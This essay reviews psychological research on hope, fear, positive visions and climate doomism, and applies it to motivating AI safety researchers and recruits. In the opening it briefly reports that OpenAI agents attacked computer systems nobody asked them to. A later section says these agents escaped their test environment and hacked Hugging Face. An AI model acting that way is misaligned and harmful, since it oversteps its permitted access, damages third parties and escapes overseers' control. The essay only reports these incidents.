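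In January, Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he thought export controls on chips could give democracies a little time. By September he had decided that companies must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack (Amodei, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposes that each leading company let outside evaluators work inside it, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research on today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

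The September essay still opens with the benefits, and with Amodei's father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But most of what follows is about how to reach the future he had described in 2024. A route that looked closed to him in January was his main proposal eight months later. His change of mind also suggests why hope should not depend on a single plan, since a route that looks open now could close just as quickly.

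### Expectancy and value

Expectancy-value theory separates how much people want something from how likely they think they are to get it. It holds that people take up a task and persist at it when they expect to succeed and value what success would bring. John Atkinson developed an early version in the 1950s, and Jacquelynne Eccles, Allan Wigfield and others have since used it to explain which subjects pupils choose. Later versions also include the drawbacks of a task, such as effort, anxiety and having to give up other things.

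A simple form of the theory is:

motivation = E × V − C

Here E is the expected chance of success, V is the value of success and C is the cost of trying. Suppose a student considering a career in AI safety puts E at 0.05, V at 10 and C at 1. These numbers are invented, since nobody can count units of value or motivation, but they show how the parts interact.

| Case | E | V | C | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
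| At first | 0.05 | 10 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A vision doubles V | 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| A better route raises E | 0.15 | 10 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Both | 0.15 | 20 | 1 | +2 |

The vision brings the student from reluctance to indifference, while a credible route to success makes him willing to start. This difference doesn't prove that E matters more than V, because the example triples E but only doubles V, and tripling V would also have given +0.5. E and V multiply each other, so when E is 0.05, each extra unit of value adds only 0.05 to motivation, and when E is zero, a vision adds nothing. For someone who already has a realistic way to contribute, with E at 0.15, the same vision adds three times as much motivation as it does for the student.

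In this formula, E is the student's chance of making the difference he cares about, not the chance that humanity survives, so it depends on both response efficacy and self-efficacy. Even a student with a p(doom) of 10% might have a very low E if he thinks others will solve the problem without him. Hardly anyone has a 5% chance of personally saving the world. People can still stay motivated if they value the outcome enormously, or if they count something smaller as success, such as getting one developer to adopt one test.

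V may already be high for most people in the field. A researcher who believes that AI could kill everyone she loves has a strong reason to prevent it, and the prospect of a cure for Alzheimer's disease may add little to her motivation. A positive vision would probably add more for someone who finds human extinction too abstract to care about, or who thinks the present world is hardly worth saving.

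The best evidence that expectancy and value multiply comes from schools. Nagengast and colleagues (2011), in *Who Took the "×" Out of Expectancy-Value Theory?*, analysed answers from nearly 400,000 pupils in 57 countries. Pupils were more likely to want a scientific career if they thought they were good at science and if they enjoyed it, and those with both were slightly more interested than the two separate effects would predict. The survey was taken at one time, so it can't show what caused what. It also measured enjoyment of science itself, not of a distant result. If the finding carries over to AI safety, interesting daily work could matter at least as much as an inspiring future.

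A vision might still affect how likely success seems. John Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined a candidate winning then thought he was more likely to win. Imagining a victory is not evidence that it will happen, so a vivid account of the future that made readers more confident about AI in this way would encourage wishful thinking.

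### Fantasies and expectations

Gabriele Oettingen, a psychologist at New York University, has spent decades studying how people's thoughts about the future affect what they do. She distinguishes positive expectations, which are judgements that an outcome is likely, from positive fantasies, which are pleasant daydreams about an outcome regardless of how likely it is.

Oettingen and Wadden (1991), in *Expectation, Fantasy, and Weight Loss*, followed 25 obese women through a year-long weight-loss programme. At the start, the women said how likely they were to succeed and completed short imaginary scenes about dieting and its results. Women who expected to succeed lost about 12 kg more than those who doubted it, but women with positive fantasies lost about 11 kg less than those with more negative ones.

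Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, found the same pattern in four more groups. One was 83 German students about to look for work. Two years later, those who had fantasised most about their success had sent fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less, while those who had thought success likely had done better. Another group was 58 patients awaiting a hip replacement, and physiotherapists reported how well the patients moved after surgery. The other two groups were students who had a crush on someone and students facing an exam.

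Those studies measured fantasies that people already had, so perhaps people who avoid effort daydream more. Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, addressed this by telling volunteers what to imagine. Those who pictured an ideal future had less energy than those who pictured a less perfect one, judging by their own reports and by their systolic blood pressure, which rises when people prepare for effort. In one experiment, students who had imagined a wonderful week ahead got less done that week. Oettingen's explanation is that people enjoy the imagined success, relax, and fail to prepare for what could go wrong.

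The closest parallel to AI safety concerns charity. In *Positive fantasies dampen charitable giving when many resources are demanded* (2013), Kappes, Sharma and Oettingen had people imagine an ideal solution to a crisis that affected others. This made them less willing to help when helping demanded a lot of money, time or effort, but not when it demanded little. Changing careers demands a great deal. If readers of a positive vision respond in the same way, it could make them happier to sign a petition and less willing to spend ten years on alignment. (The experiments tested single decisions, so they can't tell us what happens over ten years.)

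Most of this work comes from Oettingen and her collaborators, but another laboratory found a related result. In *From Thought to Action*, Pham and Taylor (1999) had students spend a few minutes a day before an exam imagining either that they were studying for it or that they were delighted with a high grade. Imagining studying led to better planning, less anxiety and higher marks, while imagining the grade did not help, and the students who did so studied less.

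None of the people in these studies were AI researchers, and most were imagining their own success. Someone reading a reasoned essay about medicine in 2035 isn't necessarily daydreaming, especially if the essay includes repeated warnings that things could go badly. The experiments give us reason to doubt that a pleasant picture motivates people by itself, but not to expect that every description of a good future will make them lazy.

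### Putting the obstacle beside the wish

Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which a person imagines the outcome she wants and then the main obstacle to it. In one experiment in *Self-regulation of goal setting* (2001), Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter worked with pupils at a German vocational school who wanted to improve at mathematics. Some thought only about the benefits of improving, some only about the obstacles, and some alternated between the two. Two weeks later, teachers reported the pupils' effort and marks. Among those who alternated, pupils who expected to succeed tried hard and did well, while pupils who didn't expect to succeed tried less. In the other two groups, effort depended little on expectations.

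So mental contrasting makes people act on the expectations they already have. After thinking about what stands in the way, a researcher who thinks she can probably build a useful test is likely to work harder on it, while one who thinks alignment is hopeless is likely to try less hard or turn to something else, such as campaigning for a slowdown. Oettingen regards this as an advantage because it frees people from goals they can't reach, but an organiser who only wants to stop people leaving may see it as a drawback.

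Later studies usually combine mental contrasting with an if-then plan, such as "If my experiment fails, I will show the results to a colleague the same day." In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions on Goal Attainment*, Wang, Wang and Gai (2021) pooled 21 studies with 15,907 participants and found an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations. They warn that the true effect may be smaller because studies with disappointing results often go unpublished.

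Kizilcec and Cohen (2017), in *Eight-minute self-regulation intervention raises educational attainment at scale*, tested this exercise on a larger scale, randomly assigning nearly 18,000 students on two online courses to do it or not. In individualist countries such as the United States, it raised completion rates by 32% on one course and 15% on the other, but it made no difference in collectivist countries such as China and India. Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, then tried several short exercises on about 250 courses with a quarter of a million students. Making plans made students more active for the first few weeks but no more likely to finish. This makes it seem less likely that a single exercise or talk will keep people in AI safety for years.

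### What a vision needs besides a destination

A speaker might end a recruiting talk by describing a world in which nobody dies of Alzheimer's disease. To give her audience hope as well as a pleasant image, she also has to explain what stands in the way. She might say that developers can't yet tell whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. She could then describe two or three ways people are trying to solve this, what would count as progress, and which part of the work a newcomer could do in the first year. If she describes only one approach, her listeners may lose hope when it fails.

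She doesn't have to claim that any of it will probably work. Bess hopes with odds of less than one in a hundred, and a speaker who admits to a p(doom) of 80% may make her listeners less optimistic without taking away their hope. But she can't honestly invent a way for research to succeed. If she believes that no research will help in time, she can't make a hopeful case for it, however good the future she describes.

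Amodei's September plan meets many of these requirements. It identifies the obstacle, that AI's abilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them, and it sets out steps to take and a use for the time they would gain. But most of the steps are for companies and governments to take. Students can picture themselves as outside evaluators, or as alignment researchers during the extra year or two, only if somebody tells them how to train and who is hiring.

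A positive vision can be modest. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that people can imagine a future they would want to live in, and researchers who would disagree about uploaded minds or the end of work can agree that they want their children to grow old. A speaker who describes only this shared hope gives her listeners less to dream about, but she avoids some disagreements and has more time to explain what they could do.

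## What research on climate doomism shows

Climate doomism is the belief that it is too late to prevent catastrophic climate change, so there is no point in trying. Climate scientists, activists and psychologists were arguing about its effects long before AI safety researchers took up the question, and they have much more data. People who want more hope in AI safety often treat the climate debate as a warning.

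The best-known critic of doomism is Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. In *The New Climate War* (2021), he argues that people who think it is too late do as little as people who deny that the climate is warming, and that this suits fossil fuel companies. Mann thinks the situation is urgent, but he objects to telling people that they can no longer affect it.

Per Espen Stoknes, a Norwegian psychologist and economist, argues in *What We Think About When We Try Not to Think About Global Warming* (2015) that people recoil from stories of doom, and that too many such stories lead to guilt, denial and loss of interest. Researchers at Oxford found a disaster framing in more than 80% of news stories about climate. Stoknes would keep these stories but add many other kinds, because different groups respond to different ones.

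The best-known experiments tested Stoknes's charge by frightening people. Testing Mann's charge would require telling some people that it is too late and seeing what they do, so these experiments are evidence about dire messages and only indirectly about doomism. The distinction matters for AI too, because "AI will probably kill everyone" is a dire message but becomes a doomist one only if the speaker adds that nothing can be done.

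### Frightening pictures and dire articles

Two papers did a lot to spread the idea that climate fear backfires. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies, one of how people respond to pictures of climate change and one of how they respond to icons of it, such as polar bears. Frightening images got people's attention but were generally poor at making them feel personally involved. People felt most engaged by unthreatening images that related to their everyday concerns.

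These studies measured how engaged people felt, and someone who feels uninvolved today may still volunteer next year. Attention also matters to recruiters, because students have to notice AI safety before they can consider working on it.

In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed that dire messages might fail because they threaten a common belief that the world is basically just and orderly. When people are warned that innocent people will suffer terribly, they can protect this belief by deciding that the warning is wrong. In the first experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended by describing either the disastrous consequences of warming or technologies that could reduce emissions. Students who read the hopeful ending became more open to believing in global warming and more confident that science could solve it. Those who read the dire ending became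 more sceptical, especially if they believed strongly in a just world.

Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows* also describes a second experiment, with only 45 volunteers, whom the researchers recruited through Craigslist from 30 US cities. Half of them did a word exercise designed to make them think of the world as just, and they then responded to a dire video with more scepticism than the others. With about 22 people in each group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting only very large differences, of around 0.85 standard deviations. Most of the fear-appeal effects in the health research were about a third of that size, so this result needs a much bigger replication before anyone relies on it.

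Even if the result is right, it describes people who stop believing in the threat. So, like Witte's model, it applies better to students who dismiss a warning than to doomists or despairing researchers, who fully believe the warning.

### Good news can relax people

Other experiments found drawbacks to hopeful messages. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding compared people who read encouraging news about progress on carbon emissions with people who read discouraging news. Those who read the encouraging news were less concerned and less motivated to help reduce emissions. This reaction is reasonable, because another volunteer matters less when a problem already seems to be on its way to a solution.

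A report that alignment research is going well could have the same effect on a student choosing between AI safety and another career. A positive vision does not include a claim about progress, though some readers may infer one.

Jennifer Marlon and colleagues surveyed Americans for *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (2019). Some respondents had what the researchers called constructive hope, which came from thinking that people can and will act. These respondents were more likely to support climate policies and to take political action. Respondents with false hope, such as the belief that God or nature will take care of the problem, were less likely to do either. Those who worried that humanity might not do enough also tended to support action more, while those who thought humanity could do nothing tended to support it less.

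Doomism is the belief that humanity can do nothing, so this survey tests Mann's charge more directly than the experiments do, and its results support him. But it can't show that doomism caused the inaction. For example, people who already dislike carbon taxes may find it convenient to believe that the taxes wouldn't work.

### The same message raised sharing and lowered effort

The largest experiment on climate messages, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), involved 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of eleven short interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention used "doom and gloom" descriptions of the consequences of climate change to make people feel bad. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and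 willingness to share climate information on social media. Participants could also plant real trees by doing up to eight pages of a tedious task, searching for certain combinations of digits.

The effect of the doom and gloom message depended on the outcome measured. It increased willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But it reduced the number of trees people planted, and it lowered support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate.

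Writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future also reduced tree planting, as did an appeal to work together. Neither is a message of despair, which casts doubt on the possibility, raised by Vlasceanu and colleagues, that gloom reduced planting by making people feel helpless. The interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience, though some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time. The task also made increases in planting hard to detect, because more than half of the control group completed all eight pages and so could not have planted any more.

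In a linked study, academics and members of the public forecast how the interventions would affect participants in the United States. The academics predicted the effects on beliefs and policy support more accurately than the public did, but neither group could predict the effects on tree planting. This is reason for some suspicion of confident claims, from either side of the AI debate, about how doom or hope affects people's behaviour.

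### Imagining a bad future that can still be avoided

A newer experiment, with Mann among its seven authors, compared good and bad futures directly. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 interventions or to a control group. In four of the interventions, participants imagined a future in detail and wrote about it. They imagined either a bad future that could result from failing to deal with climate change or a good one that could result from acting, and it happened either to themselves or to a fictional character.

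Imagining themselves in the bad future raised people's intentions to act more than any other intervention, and it also made them angrier and more afraid. Imagining the bad future happening to someone else had a smaller effect. Neither version of the good future reliably raised intentions above the control group's.

This is probably the most awkward result in the climate literature for advocates of positive visions, because the hopeful and frightening exercises had the same format and each group had more than 370 people. It doesn't contradict Mann, though. People could still prevent the bad future, so the exercise combined alarm with the message that action matters.

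The other interventions that raised intentions were also about the future. People wrote to a child they were close to, planned a specific action, or listed ways acting could improve their own health, friendships or finances over the next six months. The last two are hopeful about a next step or a benefit only months away. An AI safety recruiter copying them would talk about the pleasure of working with good colleagues on an interesting problem, and help each student plan an application, before describing distant benefits such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

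Sinclair and colleagues' results also suggest that believing an action works may not be enough to make people take it. Information about how much various actions reduce emissions made people rate those actions as more effective, but did not make them more likely to intend to take them. The most motivating exercise did not change how effective people thought the actions were. This seems to conflict with the health research, in which fear appeals did better when they included information about how well the recommended action works.

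The wording of the question may explain part of the conflict, because participants rated how much an action would help if many people took it. Someone can agree that it would help a lot if everybody stopped flying and still see no point in cancelling her own flight. Similarly, a researcher might believe that a hundred times more alignment research would make AI safe, but that her own paper makes no difference.

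All of these outcomes were intentions that people reported within minutes. Vlasceanu and colleagues had also found that a gloomy message increased a low-effort intention, and that it stopped helping only when people had to do something tedious.

The effect of a frightening message also seems to depend on what people already care about. Is This How You Feel?, a website that collects letters from climate scientists about their feelings, describes an experiment on bird watchers. Frightening messages made them more willing to help the environment when the threat was to birds, but not when it was to humans. An AI safety talk about human extinction may therefore move listeners less than one about a threat to something smaller that they love.

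### Climate scientists who expect governments to fail

Everyone in those experiments was a volunteer who spent a few minutes on the subject. Climate scientists are much more like AI safety researchers, because they chose the problem as a career and their work involves reading bad news about it.

The Guardian's *Hopeless and broken* reports a survey of scientists who worked on assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. In January 2024, the newspaper wrote to every lead author and review editor it could reach from IPCC reports since 2018, and 380 of the 843 people contacted replied. Of those, 77% expected at least 2.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, and 42% expected more than 3°C. Only 6% thought the world would keep to 1.5°C, the most ambitious target governments had agreed on. Damian Carrington, who ran the survey,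 later wrote that the personal anguish in the replies "blew me away", Common Dreams reported.

Much of the anguish was about politics. According to The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024), many respondents felt hopeless, infuriated and scared because governments had failed to act on clear evidence. Nature's *Top climate scientists are sceptical that nations will rein in global warming* found similar anxiety in its own survey of IPCC authors, many of whom expected to see catastrophic changes in their lifetimes.

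Several of the scientists told The Guardian how they kept going, and their reasons differ. Ruth Cerezo-Mota, a climate modeller in Mexico, became depressed after a meeting in Singapore and for a while could do nothing but survive. She went back to work and says she continues so that powerful people can never claim they didn't know. She expects 3°C of warming and considers that optimistic. Her motive doesn't depend on success, since a warning can be on the record even if nobody heeds it.

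Camille Parmesan, an ecologist in France, nearly left climate science because she felt that a career of research had made no difference. She thought about becoming a nightclub singer. This is what the case against doom predicts for someone who loses her sense of efficacy. But she decided to carry on after meeting passionate young activists at the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. She did so for their sake rather than the politicians', and not because anyone had shown her that her research was working. She was still a climate scientist 15 years later.

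Henri Waisman, a policy researcher, has moments of despair and guilt that have grown stronger since he became a father. He reminds himself how much progress there has been since 2005, and that every tenth of a degree matters. Progress gives him a reason to continue, but in Hornsey and Fielding's experiment, good news about emissions made members of the public less motivated. Perhaps people already committed to a cause see progress as a sign that their effort is working, while others conclude that the effort isn't needed. That is a guess from one man's account, but it would explain why the same message might work with current researchers but not with potential recruits.

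So people can expect failure, suffer because of it, and still work for decades, but the survey doesn't show how many do. Fewer than half of the people contacted replied, and a scientist who had left the field in despair in 2010 would not have been on the list. The published results don't include how many respondents had considered quitting. The respondents were also well established. Of those who gave their age, 89% were between 40 and 69. A tenured professor who despairs still has a salary, whereas many people in AI safety are young and have no permanent job.

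Another survey suggests that experts can be pessimistic about the main climate target but less pessimistic about other goals. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (2024) surveyed 211 IPCC authors. Most doubted that the world would keep warming well below 2°C, but they were more optimistic that it would reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions in the second half of this century. Those with extreme views also overestimated how much their colleagues agreed with them. If AI safety researchers make the same mistake, someone with a p(doom) of 95% may believe that everyone who understands the problem has given up hope, and may say so to a newcomer who has no way of checking.

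### Activists and burnout

Activists are a closer match for people who campaign about AI. Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski (2015), in *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists*, interviewed American activists who had burned out. The activists described the strain of constantly caring about terrible things, but also blamed their movements, where people treated each other badly and looked down on anyone who took time to rest. A more hopeful message would not have changed this culture. But interviews with people who burned out can't show what caused it, because activists who stayed well may have been treated the same way.

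A climate activist described her movement's experience on LessWrong after another commenter asked for help coping with the idea that humanity is doomed. She belonged to Scientist Rebellion, whose members break the law to protest against inaction on climate. She thought that collapse could be ten years away and that the response to it was absurdly inadequate. Some members had become too depressed to act, and the movement came to see this as one of the main threats to its work.

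The group responded by setting up training sessions and teams to look after members' mental health. It also asked people which of their activities had an impact, which gave them energy, and what would have to change for them to continue for at least another decade. She wrote that this was working, and that they had found optimism "neither necessary nor even beneficial" for the kind of hope that drives action.

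This is one person's testimony about her own group. It includes no numbers, and members who had given up were presumably not around to contradict her. Her account does fit the psychological definition of hope, but it is hard to tell what helped. The group changed how people worked and looked after each other, as well as how they thought about the future, and the practical changes may account for most of the benefit.

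### Extinction does not come in tenths of a degree

The climate analogy is weakest on its most comforting point, that partial success counts. The Guardian reports that each extra tenth of a degree of warming would expose another 140 million people to dangerous heat, so a climate scientist who has given up on 1.5°C can still work towards 2.6°C instead of 2.7°C and know that the difference matters. AI safety researchers trying to prevent human extinction don't have this reassurance, because extinction either happens or it doesn't.

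An AI safety researcher can still make partial progress, but only by lowering the probability of extinction. Suppose she and her colleagues lower it from 20% to 19%. With eight billion people alive, that saves 80 million lives in expectation, which is comparable to a good result in climate policy. But there is only a one in a hundred chance that their work is what saves humanity. Otherwise people would have survived without it or will die despite it, and nobody will ever find out which of the three happened. Many AI harms short of extinction, such as fraud and cyberattacks, come in degrees, so people who work on those can use Waisman's argument unchanged.

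Cerezo-Mota's reason for carrying on also depends on people being around later to ask who knew and assign blame, so it wouldn't hold if everyone died. A researcher might still want to have acted well, but only for their own satisfaction.

Climate scientists also mostly agree on what to do. Nearly three-quarters of the Guardian's respondents blamed a lack of political will for the slow response, while only 6% thought missing technology was a problem. A climate speaker can truthfully say that wind turbines and electric cars reduce emissions and keep getting cheaper. Alignment has no equivalent, so an AI safety speaker who claimed that the solutions already exist would mislead the audience.

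This difference matters less for campaigners who want to stop or slow the development of AI. Much like climate activists, they think they know the remedy and that the obstacle is political. Climate activism would therefore be a fairly good guide to how a group like PauseAI could keep its members motivated. It is a worse guide for someone trying to work out what is happening inside a neural network, because that scientific problem might not be solvable in time.

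Another advantage for IPCC authors is that describing the problem is a large part of their job. They can succeed by writing an excellent report even if every government ignores it. An alignment researcher whose method fails has failed at her own task. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities are in between, because a test that reveals a danger has succeeded even if the developer releases the model anyway.

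The climate scientists who despair and keep working still refute the idea that a bleak forecast must drive people out, since that idea was supposed to apply to people in general. Their example doesn't show that people would last as long under a forecast of extinction, because even 3°C of warming leaves most of them something to protect. The warning from the 63-country experiment applies more easily to AI safety because it is about how to judge a message. A talk on AI risk may get thousands of shares without making anyone more likely to take the harder step of joining the field. Sinclair and colleagues' result gives speakers who believe an AI disaster is preventable a reason to say so.

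The Scientist Rebellion activist's questions need the least adjustment to apply to AI safety. She thought collapse might come within ten years, yet she asked people to find a way of working that they could keep up for at least that long. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years could ask the same thing, and the answer will help them if the forecast is wrong.

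## Experiments on hopeful and fearful messages about AI risk

Few researchers have tested how people respond to messages about AI risk, and nearly all of them studied members of the public. Johanna Roniger ran the experiment most relevant to this debate for her master's dissertation at Oxford, and reported it in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* (2024). She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to join a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

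The hopeful article was about reducing the danger rather than the good future that might follow, so it was not a positive vision. In the terms of fear-appeal research, it offered response efficacy. Because the articles also gave readers different information, tone alone may not explain their different effects.

The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fearful article rated the existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. The fearful article would probably have raised perceived risk even more if readers had found it as credible as the others.

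It also did the most to raise support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Support for a pause was more likely among readers who felt afraid and less likely among those who felt hopeful. This resembles the climate experiment in which good news relaxed people. But Roniger could only assign which article people read, not how they felt, so people who already opposed a pause may have felt more hopeful to begin with.

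All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. The claim in the automatic summary under Roniger's post that hope creates greater support for regulation is therefore too strong. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of at least 0.23 standard deviations, so it could have missed a modest advantage for any of the articles. Roniger's analysis suggests that the hopeful article worked partly by making regulation seem more effective.

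The fearful and hopeful articles both slightly raised people's intentions to read more about the risks and to start a conversation about them in the next six months. These intentions are the closest thing to recruitment that Roniger measured, since a student who reads more might eventually apply for a job. But planning to read more takes far less commitment than changing careers.

Roniger asks readers to treat her results with caution. She says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and had trouble choosing a statistical analysis. Someone who tests twenty effects that don't exist should expect about one of them to look significant by chance. A commenter also noted that she used only one article for each emotional tone. If the fearful article was better written, for example, that might explain some of its effect.

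### How warnings change people's forecasts

Other studies tested warnings without a hopeful alternative. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (2023), Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 Americans and Dutch people a video or an article about the dangers of AI, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end humanity. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

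The study had no control group. Participants answered the same question twice in one sitting, and some may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. Nobody checked whether the higher estimates lasted until the following week.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin interviewed Soares on stage and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the survey both before and after the talk. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

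Newcomers to the argument changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. People who had heard a great deal about it raised theirs by an average of only three percentage points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

Soares studied the effect of his own talk, and people who choose to attend an event with that title are unusual. Still, the pattern fits the COVID-19 research on repeated warnings. The survey didn't measure how people felt, so it can't show whether one more grim talk would make an experienced researcher miserable.

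### Does a warning make safety work seem less useful?

The first premise of the case against doom is that doom-centred messages lower people's belief that their work can help. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, though their main interest was different. They had 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing AI systems can prevent harm.

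Safety testing is one of the main jobs in the field, so a student who comes to doubt it has less reason to apply. But participants answered one set of questions about testing before the reading and a different set after it, in the same order for everyone. If the second set led to more sceptical answers, the questions may explain some of the drop in confidence. The researchers also didn't ask whether people thought they could contribute to safety themselves. If an article describes the limits of safety tests accurately, its readers have good reason to lose some confidence in the tests.

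In the main experiment, 718 other people read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions described AI systems as if they were people who think and decide, while others made the same points in more mechanical language. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. If that is also true of hope and fear, a recruiter who softens the tone of a talk but keeps the content will achieve little. But the finding may well not extend to hope and fear, because calling a model "smart" is a much smaller change than replacing dread with encouragement.

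### Concern about extinction and concern about present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

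Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not quite statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Whichever headlines people read, they considered present harms more likely than catastrophes.

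Joining AI safety after a talk about extinction therefore probably won't make a student care less about biased or misused AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals from such problems, but points out that they don't settle whether it diverts funding or regulators' attention.

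Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development. The signatures would have been a rare measure of action, but their article discusses only the ratings. It also concentrates on the effects of warnings, so it provides little evidence on whether headlines about benefits would make anyone want to work on safety.

### Vivid stories and a real incident

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes Tabi Ward's honours project, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Half of the stories were about one victim, and the others used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. All the stories raised concern, and those about one victim raised it slightly more.

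The write-up contradicts itself about why stories about one victim aroused more concern than stories with statistics. The text says readers found the stories about one victim more vivid, but a graph caption says they found them less vivid. The caption is almost certainly wrong, since the statistical analysis found that the stories with statistics aroused less concern because they were less vivid. The difference in concern was only 0.06 points, so the choice between the two kinds of story matters much less than the attention it gets would suggest.

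None of the stories was about human extinction. When *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* appeared on LessWrong, a reader doubted that its advice would apply to extinction, because very specific accounts of how AI might kill everyone seem to backfire. This is plausible, since each extra detail gives a sceptic something else to find far-fetched. But the most compelling story in the study, and the only one not based on a news report, was about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. People can evidently take an invented story seriously, at least when it involves a weapon they have heard of.

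A real event can make an unfamiliar danger plausible too. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show their response to each part of a message. The first script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

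For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it. Many were horrified and no longer saw talk of catastrophic risks as fearmongering. Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time and does not report how many people took part, so its findings are suggestive at best. Still, they suggest that describing something that has already happened could be an alternative to making a warning more frightening.

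Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, which promised rapid improvements in health, lifespan, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of these claims. This was as close as any of the studies came to testing a positive vision, and the result is discouraging for recruiters who plan to open with such promises. But Engagious wrote the script as the opposing case to a message in favour of safety rules. Listeners might be more receptive to a speaker who described the same benefits as a reason to make AI safe and admitted that we might never get them.

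### Do warnings about extinction mobilise the public?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Much of its case comes from older psychological research. It cites people's wish to avoid thinking about death, and their tendency to underestimate exponential growth, which could make a sudden leap in AI seem unrealistic. It also cites evidence that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and almost nobody can relate an AI takeover to their own life.

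These explanations are reasonable guesses, but the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. It calls for controlled studies that measure what people do. It also notes that few people have searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after prominent warnings. The low number of searches shows a lack of interest but doesn't explain why people aren't interested.

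The paper's own evidence is better, but narrower. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. They saw four at a time and chose the most and least compelling of each set. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

This method shows only how the messages rank against each other. One theme has to come last even if all six would get people to act, so the result isn't evidence that talk of extinction puts people off. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that left its user doubting what was real, lowered the average for the mental health theme. And people who find a message compelling do not necessarily sign a petition, let alone look for a new job.

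The results for young people are more relevant to recruiters. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but it came fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Though still below average, this ranking suggests that students may be less put off by the subject than older people are.

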